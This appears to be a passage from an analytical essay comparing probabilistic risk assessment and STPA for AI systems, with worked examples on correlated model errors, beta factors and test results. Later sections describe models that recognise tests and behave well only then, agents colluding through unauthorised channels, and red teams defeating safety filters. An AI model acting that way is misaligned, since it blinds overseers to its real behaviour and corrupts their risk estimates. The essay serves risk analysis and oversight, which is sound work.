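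A more serious weakness is how the framework combines scenarios. An ordinary PRA adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. This framework reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that an average can't hide a serious one. Suppose an assessor finds 100 unrelated scenarios, each with a probability of 0.005 and a severity of HSL-2. Each gets level 4, and so does the system as a whole. The probability that at least one of them happens is about 39 per cent, nearly eighty times as high as for one alone. (A separate table in the report counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice.)

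Wisakanto and colleagues had experts review the framework, but they don't report an exercise like ASSURANCE, in which seven teams separately assessed the same ammonia store. Those teams disagreed even about the length of a pipe, so teams using the framework could easily disagree about how often someone will try to mislead an assistant.

### When nobody can specify the failures

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to identify what AI risk modeling lacks. They object that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify a system's failure modes in advance. That assumption works for machines with well-understood parts or a limited range of uses,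 but a language model operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and errors in its answers can be hard to detect.

Wortman and Kee made a similar argument about reactors, but the problem is greater for language models because even the list of their purposes is incomplete. The engineers at South Texas had missed one mechanism in a machine with a fixed purpose.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that if the scenarios in a risk model cover only part of the danger, their total is a lower bound. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly probability of 0.01 for some kind of harm. If the known scenarios add up to 0.02 and the estimates are sound, the system exceeds the limit whatever the analysts missed. If they add up to 0.003, the analysts have not shown that the system meets the limit. A lower bound can still help a company find its worst known pathway or compare two safeguards.

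This criticism comes from people who want more quantitative risk modelling. They call the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so the praise carries little weight. The framework gives assessors many places to look for risks, but its developers accept that it cannot completely address risks nobody has imagined.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply that analysts can add missing failure modes to the tree, and this works if the company restricts what the system can do. Suppose a shop's assistant can only approve a refund, refuse it or pass the case to a person. An analyst can list every wrong decision without knowing why the model would make it, and the shop can count how often each one happens. Analysts can't make a complete list for an agent that browses the web and runs its own programs, so they can't claim to have covered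 the risk by adding failure modes.

### STPA applied to an AI agent

Leveson's supporters might expect STPA to do better here, since it identifies unsafe commands instead of failures. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. His diagram includes the software, users, a human reviewer and the team responsible for safeguards.

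The most interesting results concern the people. In one causal scenario, the team detects a serious incident but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants urgent research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. An assessor who started from the model's capabilities could easily miss this. If someone lists the decision to delay, an analyst could add it to a fault tree with a management layer like Paté-Cornell's, so the reply that PRA can include management holds here too under that condition.

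Mylius writes that STPA "does not presuppose failure mechanisms". This is true of STPA's third step, where an analyst can write "the team shuts the agent down too late" before knowing why. In that narrow sense, the objection to PRA does not apply to STPA.

But STPA needs other lists. Mylius started from an existing threat model with 18 hazards, and he had to draw the controllers and the commands that pass between them. The operator in the two-pump plant has only a few commands, but an agent that writes its own programs has a practically unlimited number, so the analyst must group them under headings such as "requests data" and then imagine the dangerous ones in each group. STPA therefore avoids only part of the difficulty, but this is still useful because a company is more likely to know its teams, tools and safeguards than all the ways a model can go wrong.

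The evidence that STPA works for such systems is thin. Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes but did not apply another method to the same scenario for comparison. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system. He also cites a pilot study at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This result is encouraging, but the study dealt with the reliability of Google's services and was published in 2021, before companies had agents like these.

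### Steps that succeed together

Leveson's charge that PRA assumes independence is mostly false for careful nuclear studies but much fairer for AI. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models of AI misuse treat their parameters as independent, and they call this assumption "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at one part of a harmful task will probably be good at the other parts too.

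Suppose a harmful project needs five steps, and analysts don't know how capable a new model is. With probability 0.1 it is very capable, and each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise each step succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The average chance of success per step is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets:

0.099⁵ = 0.0000095

The correct figure comes almost entirely from the case in which the model is very capable:

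0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059

This is about 6,200 times as high. Broad bands don't rescue the first estimate, because the likelihood moves from LL-3 to LL-7.

Jackson and colleagues explain that modellers leave out dependence because nobody has the data to estimate a correlation for every pair of parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten form 45. But the example needs only one extra variable, the model's capability. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependence between steps. The analysts' reply that PRA can handle dependence holds here if modellers include it, but according to Jackson and colleagues most have not.

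### Two models and the same question

Companies often use one language model to check another, or ask several models and take the majority answer. In a fault tree, the first model's error and the checker's error go under an AND gate, and multiplying their probabilities is correct only if the two errors are independent.

Let q(x) be the probability that input x defeats a model. Suppose that q is the same for both models and that, once x is fixed, one model's failure does not affect the other's. Both then fail on x with probability q(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

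E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much q differs from one input to another. If every input were equally hard, the variance would be zero and multiplying would be correct. Suppose instead that a tenth of inputs have q = 0.1 and the rest have q = 0. Each model fails on 1 per cent of inputs, so the independent calculation gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The true figure is:

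0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001

The models fail together ten times as often as the independent calculation predicts because the same inputs are hard for both, although neither model influences the other. If the two models have different strengths, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. The covariance could be negative, and the pair would then fail together less often than independent models.

Language models seem to share many weaknesses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had independently got 60 per cent of the questions wrong, the chance that even one question was missed by all 37 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, but the models' errors were clearly not independent.

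*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in one dataset with 349 models and another with 71, that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta unsurprisingly did so on 97 per cent of the questions that both missed, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99.8 per cent. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so two better models may be less independent than buyers expect.

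This agreement rate measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It differs from a beta factor, which measures how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Both matter if a company detects errors by comparing the models' answers, because it misses an error only when both models make the same one.

A recent test of models on Colombian law shows the effect on voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on 99.6 per cent. (Weak models in the group may also have dragged the vote down.)

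At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer. That seems too generous, because if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on about 98.7 per cent of them.

### Whether a beta factor would stay stable

Estimating a beta factor is far easier for language models than for pumps. A plant with two pumps would have one joint failure about every 1,700 years, whereas two models can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon. A researcher can estimate the beta factor, E[q²] / E[q] in the notation above, as the share of the questions the first model got wrong that the second also got wrong.

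But this figure is specific to one mix of questions. Suppose a model fails on an ordinary question with probability 0.001 and on a trick question with probability 0.5. The table shows the results for the same two models on three mixes.

| Share of trick questions | One model fails | Both fail | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00105 | 0.000026 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.42 |
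| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

An attacker can move a company from the first row to the last by deliberately sending prompts that defeat language models. People search for such prompts, whereas nobody searches for the oil that will ruin both pumps.

The beta factor can also rise when the models improve. If developers cut each model's failure rate on ordinary questions to a tenth, single failures in the first row fall from 0.00105 to 0.00015. Joint failures hardly change, because they come almost entirely from the trick questions, so the beta factor rises from 0.025 to 0.17.

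The reply that analysts can estimate common-cause failure from data therefore holds for a particular pair of models with a known and stable mix of inputs, but not when an analyst applies a published beta factor to new models, new users or deliberate attacks. Shared weaknesses can also affect many organisations. Wisakanto and colleagues describe hospitals that adopt similar diagnostic models and so all give worse care to the same group of patients. They say the field most needs methods for modelling such correlated failures.

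### Agents that influence one another

Agents can also fail together because one influences another. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents in the same test and intends to isolate them, but they find a way to exchange messages.

The formula for E[q²] does not cover this case because, although it allows for inputs that are hard for every model, it assumes that one model's failure does not cause another's. If the agents were isolated and each independently started to misbehave with probability 0.001, on average about one would, and hundreds misbehaving at once would be practically impossible. If they can communicate and tend to follow a lead, one is enough to lead the others to misbehave. The chance that at least one starts is 70 per cent, and it rises as more agents are added.

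A fault tree can represent the danger if the analyst includes the failure of isolation as a basic event, instead of assuming that the design guarantees isolation. An STPA diagram of the test as designed would show no connection between the agents. An analyst using Mylius's list of 18 hazards would still have reason to look for one, because the list includes an agent setting up unauthorised communication channels. However, that hazard came from the threat model, not from the STPA built on it.

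### Rankings from artificial experts

Apostolakis defended PRA as a way to rank risks even if the totals are wrong. Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for using several risk models at once. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, and for many decisions the ranking matters more than the estimate.

Experts who understand both AI and a field such as computer security are scarce and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to play the role of experts and estimate the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues report promising results, including estimates that correlate highly with those of human experts. They also warn of circular reasoning, because the assessor is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

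Correlated errors make ten artificial experts worth much less than ten people with separate experience. If the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times the variance for a single expert. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.6:

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

The ten models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts (1/0.64). If they all rank the same safeguard first, it may be mainly because they were trained on much the same text.

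### Test results as probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors use test results as evidence for a step in a pathway. In their example, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) gets past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts under certain conditions. They rightly call this partial evidence, because an attacker may try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97 per cent. But if the filter's response depends only on the kind of request, repeating the same request doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

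A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. The testers may not have found the right prompt, so Wisakanto and colleagues treat red-team results as a lower bound on what a system can do. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Wisakanto and colleagues write that red teams increasingly struggle with models that can do this, and participants in Jackson's workshop raised the same concern, but neither paper measures how often models do it.

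An agent that recognises it is being tested could look worse or better than it is. It might, for example, break rules to find out how the test is scored, which it would have no reason to do in ordinary work, or it might behave well only when it recognises a test.

The optimistic error is more dangerous. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of all other cases, including real use. The tests will show a rate of:

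0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The true rate in use is ten times the 1 in 1,000 measured in tests. Running more tests will only make that measurement more precise. If the model recognised every test, 30,000 tests without an incident would appear to show, by the 3/p rule, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 100.

Being tested is an operating condition for a language model, as rain is for a driverless car. Waymo can wait for a rainy day and record how its cars perform, but a tester can't observe how a model behaves in ordinary use through a test that the model recognises. The company testing the model has to make its tests indistinguishable from real work or count errors in the real work itself.

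It is practical to count errors in real use when they are common and people can check them. A law firm could have its lawyers review a random sample of an AI assistant's answers each month and calculate an error rate. The reply that a learned component can have a measurable failure rate holds in this case, as long as the questions and the model stay much the same. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment after a major update to the model or when someone discovers a new way to attack it.

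The reply fails for a rare catastrophe if the only evidence comes from tests the AI model may recognise. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check an estimate of such a risk against outcomes, because the purpose of the risk model is to prevent those outcomes. They suggest checking parts of the estimate instead. Researchers can give novices access to an AI model, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the result with the figure in the risk model. This tests one step of one pathway and provides no evidence about pathways that nobody has listed.
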